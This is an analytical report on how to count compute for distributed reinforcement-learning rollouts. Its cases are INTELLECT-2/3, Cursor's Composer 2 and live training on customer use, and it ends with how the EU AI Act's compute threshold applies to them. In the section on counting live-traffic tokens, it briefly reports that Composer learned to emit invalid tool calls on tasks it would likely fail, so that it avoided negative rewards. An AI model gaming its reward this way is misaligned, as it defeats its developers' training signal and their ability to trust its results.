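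Prime Intellect kept the asynchronous design, which *INTELLECT-3*, its announcement of the model, calls the only practical way to scale reinforcement learning to long tasks with tools. The fleet now switched to new weights in the middle of a rollout, and the trainer discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the weights. A step took about 25 minutes and would have taken more than twice as long without these mid-rollout switches. Senghaas and colleagues say that PRIME-RL, the company's training software, can run inference across several clusters, so the return to one cluster was not technically necessary.

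Switching weights mid-rollout would complicate a check like TOPLOC. A validator would need every version of the weights and a record of the token at which each was first used. If the fleet also kept intermediate results from the old weights after a switch, a single pass over the finished text would not reproduce the values the fleet computed.

FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3.1*, a copy of the successor's model card, describes further reinforcement learning with the same software. By July 2026, Prime Intellect was running a cloud platform on which customers adapt open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). Others have continued to train models on scattered machines. The Pluralis run with 14 Macs used the same division of labor as INTELLECT-2, though with a smaller model. SAPO, a method from Gensyn, has no central trainer.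 Participants train their own models, which can differ in design, and exchange rollouts as text. Blagoev and colleagues, two of whom work at Gensyn, knew of no active system in 2025 that paid its participants.

### Who would report the compute

Only Prime Intellect could have reported a compute total for INTELLECT-2, because the contributors knew only about their own work. Prime Intellect's orchestrator tracked every machine, its validators received every file, and the ledger recorded each machine's contributions. A regulator would have had trouble finding the contributors, since most of the 18 whom Jaghouar and colleagues thank individually appear under pseudonyms. A developer that rents a commercial fleet, by contrast, has a contract with a company that can answer questions.

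A rule that made each hardware owner report only its own compute would miss a run like this. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and 1,000 volunteers generate the rollouts for the example run. Each volunteer performs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the developer performs 9.5 × 10²⁴, so none of them exceeds the threshold, although the run as a whole does. If the rule instead assigned rollouts to whoever updates the weights with them, the developer would have to report 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

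That solution requires a single trainer. If 100 participants each train a model on a shared pool of rollouts, as in SAPO, counting the whole pool toward every model would count the same operations 100 times. Counting only what each participant generated would leave out, on average, 99% of the compute used to generate the rollouts its model learned from. Jaghouar and colleagues planned to replace the central orchestrator with a peer-to-peer network. Without a coordinator, an inspector might also have to assemble the total from the participants' own records.

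## Composer 2: rollouts in several regions, updates in one

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team at the software company Cursor, describes the training run for Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code. Cursor ran the trainer and hired Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, to run the rollout fleet on clusters in the United States and Europe, whereas INTELLECT-2's rollouts came from volunteers.

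### The base model and what Cursor added

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor first continued its pre-training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. The launch announcement did not mention Kimi, and users worked out the model's origin.

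The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, as saying that Moonshot's base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, has the same base, and The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of its compute went into extra training and reinforcement learning. If the base and Cursor's training make up all the compute, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot for Composer 2 and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5. These ratios can't be converted into a FLOP total, because neither statement gives the unit or makes clear whether rollouts are included. Whether Moonshot's compute counts toward Cursor's total depends on how a law treats modified models.

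On Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' coding sessions, the extra training raised the score from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, the score rose from 65.1 to 73.7 in Cursor's tests, but Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 with its own setup. The gains also include the effect of continued pre-training, so they don't measure what the rollouts alone contributed.

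### Where the rollouts ran

The run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. The CPUs ran the environments, each a virtual machine in which the model could edit files, run commands and use a browser. Fireworks AI supplied the text generation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano recalls four clusters in total, one of which did all the training. A Fireworks blog post quotes him as saying that the run used three clusters and sometimes four.

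Cassano's main reason for spreading out the rollouts was that large single clusters are hard to find. Spreading them out also let Cursor generate rollouts on some of the GPUs that served Composer 1.5, the previous model, when few customers were using it. Other inference GPUs sometimes ran evaluations of new checkpoints. An inspector who knew only each site's GPU-hours could not tell serving, rollouts and evaluations apart, and would need records of which job ran on which GPUs.

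Cursor may not face the same shortage again. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that SpaceX has acquired Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and that a model trained from scratch is in development. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the training has access to Colossus 2, a supercomputer equivalent to a million H100s. Prime Intellect moved its rollouts back to one cluster for INTELLECT-3, and Cursor could do the same.

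Cassano disputes the common view that rollouts take more compute than updates. He says a fully optimized fleet needs only one GPU for every three in the trainer. That ratio matches the example run's 2N for generating and 6N for updating if the trainer keeps every token and skips separate rescoring. But it is a theoretical limit, and Cursor has not published how many GPUs it used for rollouts and for updates. Reflection's Beam was far from that limit, and Kimi K2.5 would need even larger batches to reach it because it uses a smaller fraction of its experts for each token (eight of 384).

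### Weight sync through shared storage

A training step took between 5 and 15 minutes. After each one, the trainer uploaded a weight delta to a shared S3 bucket, a storage area in Amazon's cloud. Each rollout cluster downloaded the delta and rebuilt the new version of the model. The clusters needed no direct connection to the trainer, so an inspector monitoring the network would have to examine each side's traffic with the storage service.

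The upload and the download both ran in parallel. Each process in the trainer kept a copy of the part of the model it had last uploaded, compared it with the new weights and uploaded the difference. The inference servers split the download among themselves. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, in the same interview as Cassano, says the transfer usually took less than a minute and generation paused for perhaps 30 seconds while the servers swapped the weights.

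Servers could switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout, as INTELLECT-3's did. This reduced staleness, which would otherwise have been considerable because each rollout was a whole coding session. Dzhulgakov says sessions typically took five to ten minutes, and longer for harder tasks. When a session outgrew the model's context window, the model wrote a summary and continued from it, so one rollout could contain several stretches of generation. A compute count therefore has to use tokens, because the number of rollouts is a poor measure of the work involved.

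### Why most 16-bit weights stay the same

The trainer normally stores each weight at 32-bit precision and rounds it to a shorter format for the model's forward passes. A common choice is BF16, a 16-bit format that uses seven bits for a number's leading digits. Seven bits allow 128 values between one power of two and the next, so neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. The gaps shrink in proportion for smaller weights. As a rule of thumb, a weight has to change by about 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes.

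Most updates in reinforcement learning are much smaller than the change needed to alter a weight's 16-bit value. Adam, the usual algorithm for applying gradients, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of its typical size, so large and small gradients produce updates of similar size, close to a setting called the learning rate. A typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, but a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit value changes. If the 32-bit weight starts in the middle of its rounding interval, this takes about 13 updates in the same direction.

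About 99% of the gradients are nonzero at every step, so nearly all the weights move a little, but few cross a rounding boundary in any one step. The small updates add up in the 32-bit copy until the rounded value changes.

### How a cluster rebuilds the exact model

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe a method that follows directly from this rounding effect:

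1. The trainer rounds the new weights to 16 bits and compares them bit by bit with the last version.
2. It lists the position and new value of every weight that changed. To save space, it records the gap from one position to the next instead of the full position.
3. It compresses the list and uploads it.
4. The rollout cluster decompresses the list and overwrites the weights at those positions.

The file contains the new values, not the differences from the old ones. Adding differences would introduce rounding errors that could build up over many versions. Overwriting the old values gives the cluster an exact copy of the trainer's 16-bit model, and a checksum confirms the match.

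Each delta works only on the version before it, so a cluster that misses one can't use the next. Fireworks therefore publishes a full checkpoint every so often and deltas in between. A new or restarted cluster loads the latest full checkpoint and applies the deltas that followed.

### The bandwidth a remote fleet needs

In Fireworks' sample setup, a full checkpoint is 1,024 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte) and an average delta is 20.3 GiB, or 1.98% as much. Fireworks reports sending about 94% less data over 50 steps than if it had sent the full model every time. That is consistent with sending two full checkpoints and 48 deltas, since these total about 3,020 GiB, compared with 51,200 GiB for 50 full checkpoints.

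At one update every ten minutes, the deltas need an average of about 0.3 gigabits per second for each cluster. Sending the full checkpoint each time would need 14.7 gigabits per second. Including the two full checkpoints raises the average to 0.87, but a cluster that has applied every delta already has the same weights and could skip the full checkpoints. Transferring a 20.3 GiB delta within a minute requires a link of about 3 gigabits per second, well above the 0.3 average.

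The sample isn't a direct measurement of Composer 2. At 16 bits per weight, 1,024 GiB would hold only 550 billion parameters, about half as many as Kimi K2.5 has. According to Cursor's technical report, Composer 2's deltas compressed to "a handful of gigabytes". Dzhulgakov suggests a file perhaps 20 times smaller than a one-terabyte model, or about 50 gigabytes. At one delta every ten minutes, a 5-gigabyte file would need 0.07 gigabits per second and a 50-gigabyte file would need 0.67. An ordinary data-centre connection could carry any of these rates.

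The example run's model takes up 200 gigabytes, so a 2% delta would be 4 gigabytes. A site with a 300-megabit connection could download the delta in under two minutes, compared with an hour and a half for the full model.

With a mixture-of-experts model, the fleet may have to send more data back to the trainer than the few bytes per token that text requires. Small rounding differences can lead the fleet's software and the trainer's to choose different experts for the same token, and the trainer would then update an expert that the rollout had not used. To prevent this, the inference software returned a list of the experts it had used for each token in each expert layer, and the trainer mostly used the same ones. Assuming 60 such layers and two bytes per expert, the list adds 960 bytes per token. About 225 rollouts of 100,000 tokens each would then produce as much data, before compression,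 as one 20.3 GiB delta. In a large run, rollouts could therefore make up most of the traffic between the sites.

### How well the sparsity claim holds up

Fireworks says that more than 98% of 16-bit weights stay identical between consecutive checkpoints. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this on five open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics problems for 400 steps, using four random seeds, and compared the 16-bit weights after every step. On average, about 99% of the weights were unchanged. The share stayed above 98% even in the worst steps and between versions eight steps apart.

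Miahi and Belilovsky's explanation accounts for most of the effect. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in these models were large enough that a typical update would be small compared with the rounding gap. The measured share of unchanged weights was even higher, which they attribute partly to gradients that change direction from step to step and cancel out.

They also used the method in a training system with rollout machines around the world, connected over the public internet. For 7-billion-parameter models, uploads averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. Every transfer passed its checksum. This is good evidence that the method works outside a single cluster, but the models were far smaller than Composer 2 and the tasks were short mathematics and programming problems.

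Cursor used Adam for Composer 2's reinforcement learning, which meets one important condition for the explanation to apply. It may not apply to Muon, a newer algorithm that scales updates differently. Cursor used Muon for the continued pre-training of Composer 2.5, but did not say in its announcement which algorithm it used for reinforcement learning. A higher learning rate also changes more weights, because it makes each update larger. Developers have limited room to raise it, since training became unstable above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests.

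Composer 2 also used a 4-bit format for many of its forward passes, so the 16-bit figure is only an indirect guide. Coarser rounding should hide more updates. But Jiang (2026), an engineer at the cloud company Modal, notes in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* that in some low-precision formats a group of weights shares a scale factor, which the delta must also reproduce. Jiang also reports that in a run with an 8-bit model, about 0.15% of the weights changed in the first step and about 0.5% in later ones. The claim is therefore plausible for Composer 2, and its small deltas support it, but nobody outside Cursor and Fireworks has measured it on a model of that size.

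The sync system also produces records that an inspector could use. In Modal's version, each request to a rollout server lists the acceptable versions of the weights, and the response includes the version used. Cursor's trainer saved finished groups of rollouts with their version numbers so that it could recover after a crash. Such records, if a developer kept them, would link each batch of rollouts to a point in the training run. Fireworks could separately report how many tokens it had generated for Cursor, though only Cursor would know which of them the trainer had used.

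### Training on live customer use

All the rollouts described so far were generated only for training. Cursor also trains models on their work for customers. For Composer, it calls this real-time reinforcement learning. A customer makes a request, the model responds, and the customer's reaction becomes the reward. The same computation therefore serves the customer and generates the rollout.

Cursor did this first with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified example. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore gets the highest expected reward by making a suggestion only when the probability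 is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to others.

The training method assumes the data comes from the current policy, so Cursor has to give each new version to customers before it can collect data for the next update. Deploying a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which makes such short cycles possible. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected far fewer.

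*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a longer cycle, in which Cursor releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from customer sessions, turns the customers' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then benchmarks the new version and releases it if the results aren't noticeably worse.

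In a comparison with live users of Composer 1.5, Cursor reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the customer's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. But with so much traffic, Cursor could measure even small changes reliably, and the improvements are in customer behavior rather than test scores.

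Live training is less efficient than training on simulated tasks. Each customer request gets only one answer, so the trainer can't compare several rollouts for the same prompt. The signal is noisy, and updates need large batches. Cassano adds that GPUs spend a long time idle because the data has to come from the current model. He also says the model has to be good before live training can begin, because customers would otherwise stop using it.

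### Counting a computation with two uses

When a response both serves a customer and trains the model, no measurement can determine how much of the compute belongs to training, so any counting rule has to be a convention. The rule could include all the tokens generated for customers, only those the trainer used, or only the computation that would not have happened without training.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose the example run's 10 trillion generated tokens had been answers to customers, and the trainer again kept 2.5 trillion of them. Pre-training, rescoring and updating would still take 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the last column, the developer serves 100 trillion tokens but trains on the same 2.5 trillion.

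| Convention | Total if customers received 10 trillion tokens | Total if customers received 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count all served tokens | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | 2.95 × 10²⁵ |
| Count only tokens used in updates | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | 1.00 × 10²⁵ |
| Count only the extra computation | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

Counting everything is the easiest rule to check, because an inspector needs to know only how much text was served, not what happened to it. A developer also can't lower the total by discarding rollouts. But the total would depend mainly on the product's popularity. In the table, it more than doubles even though the trainer does the same work and produces the same model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write of trillions of tokens of customer use and billions collected per cycle, so for Cursor most of the compute counted this way might have no effect on the weights. The rule would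 also have to define which traffic it covers, because a developer could set aside a few servers for collecting data and claim that the rest were irrelevant.

If only tokens used in updates are counted, the total depends on the developer's choice of data and no longer on the product's popularity. Cursor at first discarded Composer's responses if they contained an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping such responses as negative examples. Under this rule, the fix would have increased the counted training compute although the model had generated the same text for the same customers. The rule also ignores the value of selection, because a developer that trains on the most useful quarter of 10 trillion tokens would report the same total as one that had only 2.5 trillion to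 train on, despite having an advantage.

Developers could reasonably object to counting generation that they would have had to run for customers anyway. Counting only the extra computation addresses this by treating that generation as zero and including only work such as rescoring, updating and generating additional samples. But two developers could then train equally capable models on the same number of tokens and report different totals because one used customer requests and the other used simulated tasks. In the example run, replacing simulated tasks with customer requests would lower the total from 1.15 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below a threshold of 10²⁵. A developer near the threshold would therefore have a reason to train on customer requests, perhaps by offering free use of its product in return for data. The inspector would then have to judge which requests customers would have made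 anyway.

This convention also has to specify that "extra" refers to operations, not money. The additional cost may have been small when Cursor borrowed idle GPUs from Composer 1.5, since it already had the hardware. But the simulated rollouts that ran on them were all additional computation, so the rule should count them in full.

For live traffic, counting only the tokens used in updates seems the least distorting choice. It treats customer tokens and simulated tokens the same once they are used in an update, and it doesn't penalize a developer for having more customers. Discarded simulated rollouts should count as well, because the developer generated them only for training. A rule that treated the two sources differently would need reliable records of each rollout's purpose. Otherwise, a developer could label simulated sessions as customer use to avoid counting the discarded ones.

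Live training also has no natural end point at which to total the compute. Suppose a model with 32 billion active parameters trains on 5 billion generated tokens every five hours for a year. Generating, rescoring and updating on those tokens would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although each cycle would use at most 1.6 × 10²¹. If a law counts compute used after a model's release, it would need to specify whether each new version's total includes the compute used for earlier versions.

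## The European Union's counting rule

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the most detailed official account of that computation. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office and bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

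### The threshold and its enforcement

The Act calls a model with high-impact capabilities a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it must prove this, and the duties apply while the Commission decides.

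The 2026 amendments to the Act seem not to have changed the threshold. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the 10²⁵ figure in its summary of the main amendment, the Digital Omnibus of July 2026, which mostly postpones rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission can adjust the figure without new legislation. The Commission's own page listed only the 18 July 2025 version of the guidelines when it was archived in May 2026. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. The first date is probably an error for 2025, and neither is good evidence that the guidelines were amended.

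Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Fines may be slow to come. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office intends to continue technical talks with companies and use its formal powers when talks fall short. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This deadline can also apply to versions released today, because the Commission treats everything the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as one model.

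### Why rollouts count

Recital 111, one of the explanatory statements at the start of the Act, includes in the cumulative total the compute used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule in paragraph 119 of its guidelines, under which providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

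Paragraph 120 covers synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. A provider that trains on such data must count the forward passes that generated it, "including discarded data". In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best 10.

The annex does not mention rollouts or reinforcement learning by name, but rollouts fit the description. The European Commission defines synthetic data in its FAQ as training data created artificially by algorithms, including other models, rather than taken from real-world sources. A rollout on a simulated task is text that a model generates for use in training. The example of 100 samples also resembles the way some GRPO trainers drop uninformative groups of rollouts.

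Rollouts would count toward the total even if a developer objected that they are part of training itself, while "synthetic data" usually means a dataset finished before training starts. In the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the draft that preceded the guidelines, the AI Office counted both activities that form part of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and activities that feed directly into it, such as generating synthetic data. The general rule in paragraph 119 is at least as broad.

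The objection is stronger for discarded rollouts. A rollout that the trainer never used did not itself change the model, so without paragraph 120 a developer could claim that it contributed nothing. The Commission's reasoning answers this claim for rollouts dropped as uninformative, because the developer cannot tell which groups will have mixed results until the fleet has generated them. The reasoning is weaker for rollouts that finished too late or were lost in a crash, because the trainer could have obtained the others without them. But the wording makes no exception for such waste, so the safer reading is that every discarded rollout counts.

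The term "forward passes" covers the prompts and tool outputs that a fleet processes as well as the tokens it generates. A developer with a fleet like Reflection's would therefore report far too little compute if it counted only generated tokens.

### Where the machines are and who owns them

The annex applies regardless of where the chips are or who owns them. The Commission defines the total by the computation's purpose, so a forward pass that contributes to the model counts equally whether it runs on a rented server in another country or next to the trainer. The Act also applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

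In the consultation draft, the AI Office recognised that a provider might buy synthetic data from a third party and not know how much the supplier had discarded. The draft let the provider make a reasonable estimate and document the method rather than leave the compute out. The problem should be smaller for a rented rollout fleet like the one Cursor used for Composer 2, because the supplier can report its token count.

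The rule also deals with the example run's 1,000 volunteers, none of whom comes near the threshold alone. The model's provider must report, and the Commission says the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the coordinator, which would be Prime Intellect in a run like INTELLECT-2. The Commission says the consortium itself could be the provider instead, but the rule would still be hard to apply to a network without a coordinator, such as SAPO. If the network's shared pool of rollouts is not public, paragraph 120 seems to require each participant to count all the compute that generated the rollouts it used, even if others count it too.

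### What a developer may leave out

Paragraph 122 lists compute that providers need not include. The European Commission says the list includes compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. That reason makes much more sense for text that a developer finds on the internet, whose origin it may not know, than for rollouts that the developer generated and then published.

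Read literally, though, the exemption covers a developer's own rollouts if they are published. If the developer in the example run published all its rollouts, its total would fall by 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 9.5 × 10²⁴, which is under the threshold. Publishing only the 2.5 trillion tokens that the trainer kept might have the same effect, because paragraph 120, which contains the rule on discarded data, applies only if the model trains on data that is not public. The text does not specify when the data must become public. The Commission could reply that its reason for the exemption does not apply to a developer's own rollouts, and that the general rule still covers them. Publishing would also hurt the developer commercially, because competitors could train on the rollouts.

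The other exclusions leave less room for rollouts:

- **Evaluations and red-teaming** (attempts to make a model misbehave, to find its weaknesses) do not count if they are purely diagnostic. If a trainer later learns from the outputs, they no longer meet that condition.
- **Failed experiments** do not count if they improve the model only through what people learn from them. A developer could not exclude discarded rollouts this way, because in an ordinary run a program filters them and the trainer uses the rest. An abandoned trial run is different. If the developer throws away both its rollouts and its weights, and keeps only the lesson, the exclusion fits.
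- **Training a reward model** does not count, and neither does training a value function, a network that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. The Commission mentions only the training of these models. Running a reward model to score rollouts helps determine each update, so it should count under the general rule. In the example run, a judge as large as the policy would add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it read every generated token once.
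- **Recomputing activations to save memory** does not count. Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass, which some trainers delete and calculate again during the backward pass. Rescoring has a different purpose, so it does not qualify.

In distillation, where one model learns from another's output, the Commission also excludes the compute used to train the parent model. The compute the parent uses to generate output still counts if that output is not public. If a larger, finished model with a trillion parameters generated the example run's 10 trillion tokens instead of the policy, generation alone would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 2N FLOP per token, which is twice the threshold.

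### Companies that modify another company's model

The cumulative measure applies to models with systemic risk and to deciding whether a model is one. For other purposes, paragraph 118 uses a narrower measure, the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, uses this narrower measure. The choice of measure hardly matters at this threshold for large language models, since pre-training alone usually takes them past it.

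The guidelines do not specify whether rollouts contribute directly. In paragraph 119, the Commission treats direct contributions as one part of the wider total, and it covers synthetic data separately in the next paragraph. This suggests generating data is an indirect contribution. A developer could argue that the rollouts it kept contribute directly, particularly if the trainer uses the probabilities the fleet calculated. That argument is hard to make for discarded rollouts, because no update used them.

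| Work in the example run | FLOP | Cumulative measure | Narrower measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Generating kept rollouts | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Probably does not count |
| Generating discarded rollouts | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Does not count |
| Rescoring | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Probably counts |
| Updating | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts |
| Total | | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | About 9.5 × 10²⁴ |

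The choice has a larger effect on companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose that one company pre-trained the example run's model and another did the reinforcement learning. The original model took 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is a third of that, 2.5 × 10²⁴. If rollouts count, the second company used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 53% of the original, and would become a provider. If rollouts don't count, it used 2 × 10²⁴, or 27%, and would not. In that case neither company would have the extra duties for systemic risk, because the first company's model was below the threshold, even though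 the finished model took 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP including rollouts, which is above it.

The text leaves it unclear which measure applies here. The original model has no systemic risk, which suggests the narrower measure. But paragraph 118 requires the cumulative measure for deciding whether the modified model has systemic risk. The consultation draft avoided this problem. Under that draft, a company that modified a model without systemic risk would have become responsible if the two companies' combined compute exceeded 10²⁵ and it knew, or should have known, the original model's compute. The final guidelines no longer contain that condition, but the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider because the one-third test is only indicative.

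A company that does not know and cannot estimate the original model's compute has to use a fixed limit. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². In this example, the fixed limit is 75 times lower than the one based on the original model's actual compute, and the second company would exceed it many times over even without counting rollouts.

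For some companies, excluding rollouts is unlikely to change whether they exceed the one-third threshold. Cursor's statement about Composer 2 implies that Cursor used about three times as much compute as was used for the base model. If that ratio is in FLOP, excluding rollouts would bring Cursor below the threshold only if they made up more than eight-ninths of its compute.

### Training after release

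Article 51(2) refers to the computation used for a model's training, without limiting it to training before deployment. Recital 111 does refer to activities "prior to deployment", which seems to exclude training on live customer use, but in EU law a recital can only help to interpret an article, not override it. The European Commission also tells providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's entire lifecycle, which in its view includes development after the model reaches the market. That instruction would make little sense if training after the first release did not count.

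The recital can also be read as consistent with the guidelines. A company that trains on live use makes each update to the model before deploying the resulting version. Cursor, for example, releases a new version every five hours, and all the training for each version happens before that version is released.

The Commission treats successive versions of a model by the same provider as one model, so their compute adds up. A year of the live training described for a model with 32 billion active parameters takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including generating the tokens it uses. If training had used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the model's first release, the model would cross the threshold a little over four months later. The provider would have to notify the Commission then, or earlier if it could foresee crossing the threshold.

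It is less clear whether generating customers' answers counts. Applied literally, paragraph 120 could include every answer from which the trainer selected its data. In the case with 100 trillion served tokens, that would bring the total to 2.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the recital concerns activities intended to enhance the model, and the company generated those answers mainly to serve its customers. The Commission's definition of synthetic data does not settle the question, because a model wrote the answers but the developer collected them from real-world use.

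Counting only the answers that the trainer used would be consistent with the recital's emphasis on intent and still include generation that contributed to the model. The total would then be exactly 10²⁵, which does not exceed the threshold. The guidelines neither adopt this solution nor rule it out, and the Commission would have to add a sentence on live use to make the result predictable.

### Estimating the total

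Under the cumulative measure, the example run used 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer would have to notify the Commission. Without the discarded rollouts, the total would be exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, which does not exceed the threshold.

In the consultation draft, the AI Office assumed that pre-training accounted for the vast majority of compute and asked developers to estimate only that part before starting. The final guidelines require an estimate of cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. The developer therefore has to forecast how many rollouts it will generate, including those it will discard, possibly months before reinforcement learning starts. If the forecast is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must keep comparing it with actual use.

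The Commission allows an error margin of 30% of the reported estimate because precise figures can be hard to obtain. Omitting the rollouts from the example run's total would defeat that purpose, even though the error would fall within the margin. A developer that reported 9.5 × 10²⁴ could be out by up to 2.85 × 10²⁴, and the missing rollouts come to only 2 × 10²⁴. But a developer that knows how many rollouts it generated has no difficulty including them, and its best estimate is 1.15 × 10²⁵. The guidelines also require providers to document their assumptions, so an omission should be visible in that documentation.

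An inspector would still find it hard to prove an error in a case this close. The consultation draft presumed an approximation valid only if it changed the result by less than 5%, and omitting the rollouts would have changed it by 17%. Under the final guidelines, omitting the rollouts would push the estimate beyond the margin only if the fleet in the example run generated more than about 14 trillion tokens.

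Providers may choose how to calculate the total, and the Commission describes two approaches. One starts from the model's architecture, and for some large dense models the Commission gives the approximation 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This is the usual 6N per token for training, and it does not fit generation. If D includes the 12.5 trillion pre-training tokens and the 2.5 trillion generated tokens that the trainer kept, the formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and omits both generation and rescoring. If D instead includes all 10 trillion generated tokens, the formula counts backward passes that never happened. The developer can correct the first figure by adding 2P FLOP for each generated token and each rescored one.

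The other approach multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieved. It can count rollouts accurately only if the developer measures the fleet's utilisation separately. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which is far too high for many fleets. The example run's fleet achieves 10%, so assuming 50% would put generation at 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the true figure.

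| Method applied to the example run | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 6PD, with only the tokens used in updates | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 6PD, with all generated tokens | 1.35 × 10²⁵ |
| 6PD, plus 2P per generated or rescored token | 1.15 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time, with 40% utilisation everywhere | 1.75 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip time, with 40% for the trainer and 10% for the fleet | 1.15 × 10²⁵ |

All operations count equally regardless of numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce the total by generating rollouts in an 8-bit or 4-bit format. The Commission limits the 6PD formula, in which P is the total number of parameters, to some dense models. The formula would overstate the compute of a mixture-of-experts model such as Beam more than twentyfold, so Beam's developer would need to count the operations the model performs.

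### The industry objection

A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. The paper does not name the company or association that filed it. It also asked the Commission to limit the duties of platform services that host other companies' models and to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP. The example run would be far below that threshold under either count.

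The paper argues against tracking on the grounds that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in a large pre-training run. It argues that developers seldom use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the part they do use. This concern is reasonable for pre-training. A company may build up synthetic text over several years, with different models, and then filter it and mix it with text from other sources. By the time it assembles a training set, it may no longer know how much text it generated to obtain each part.

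Reinforcement learning usually leaves much clearer records. An asynchronous trainer that limits staleness has to track which version of the policy produced each rollout. With records like those from INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2, a developer can connect a rollout to the update that used it.

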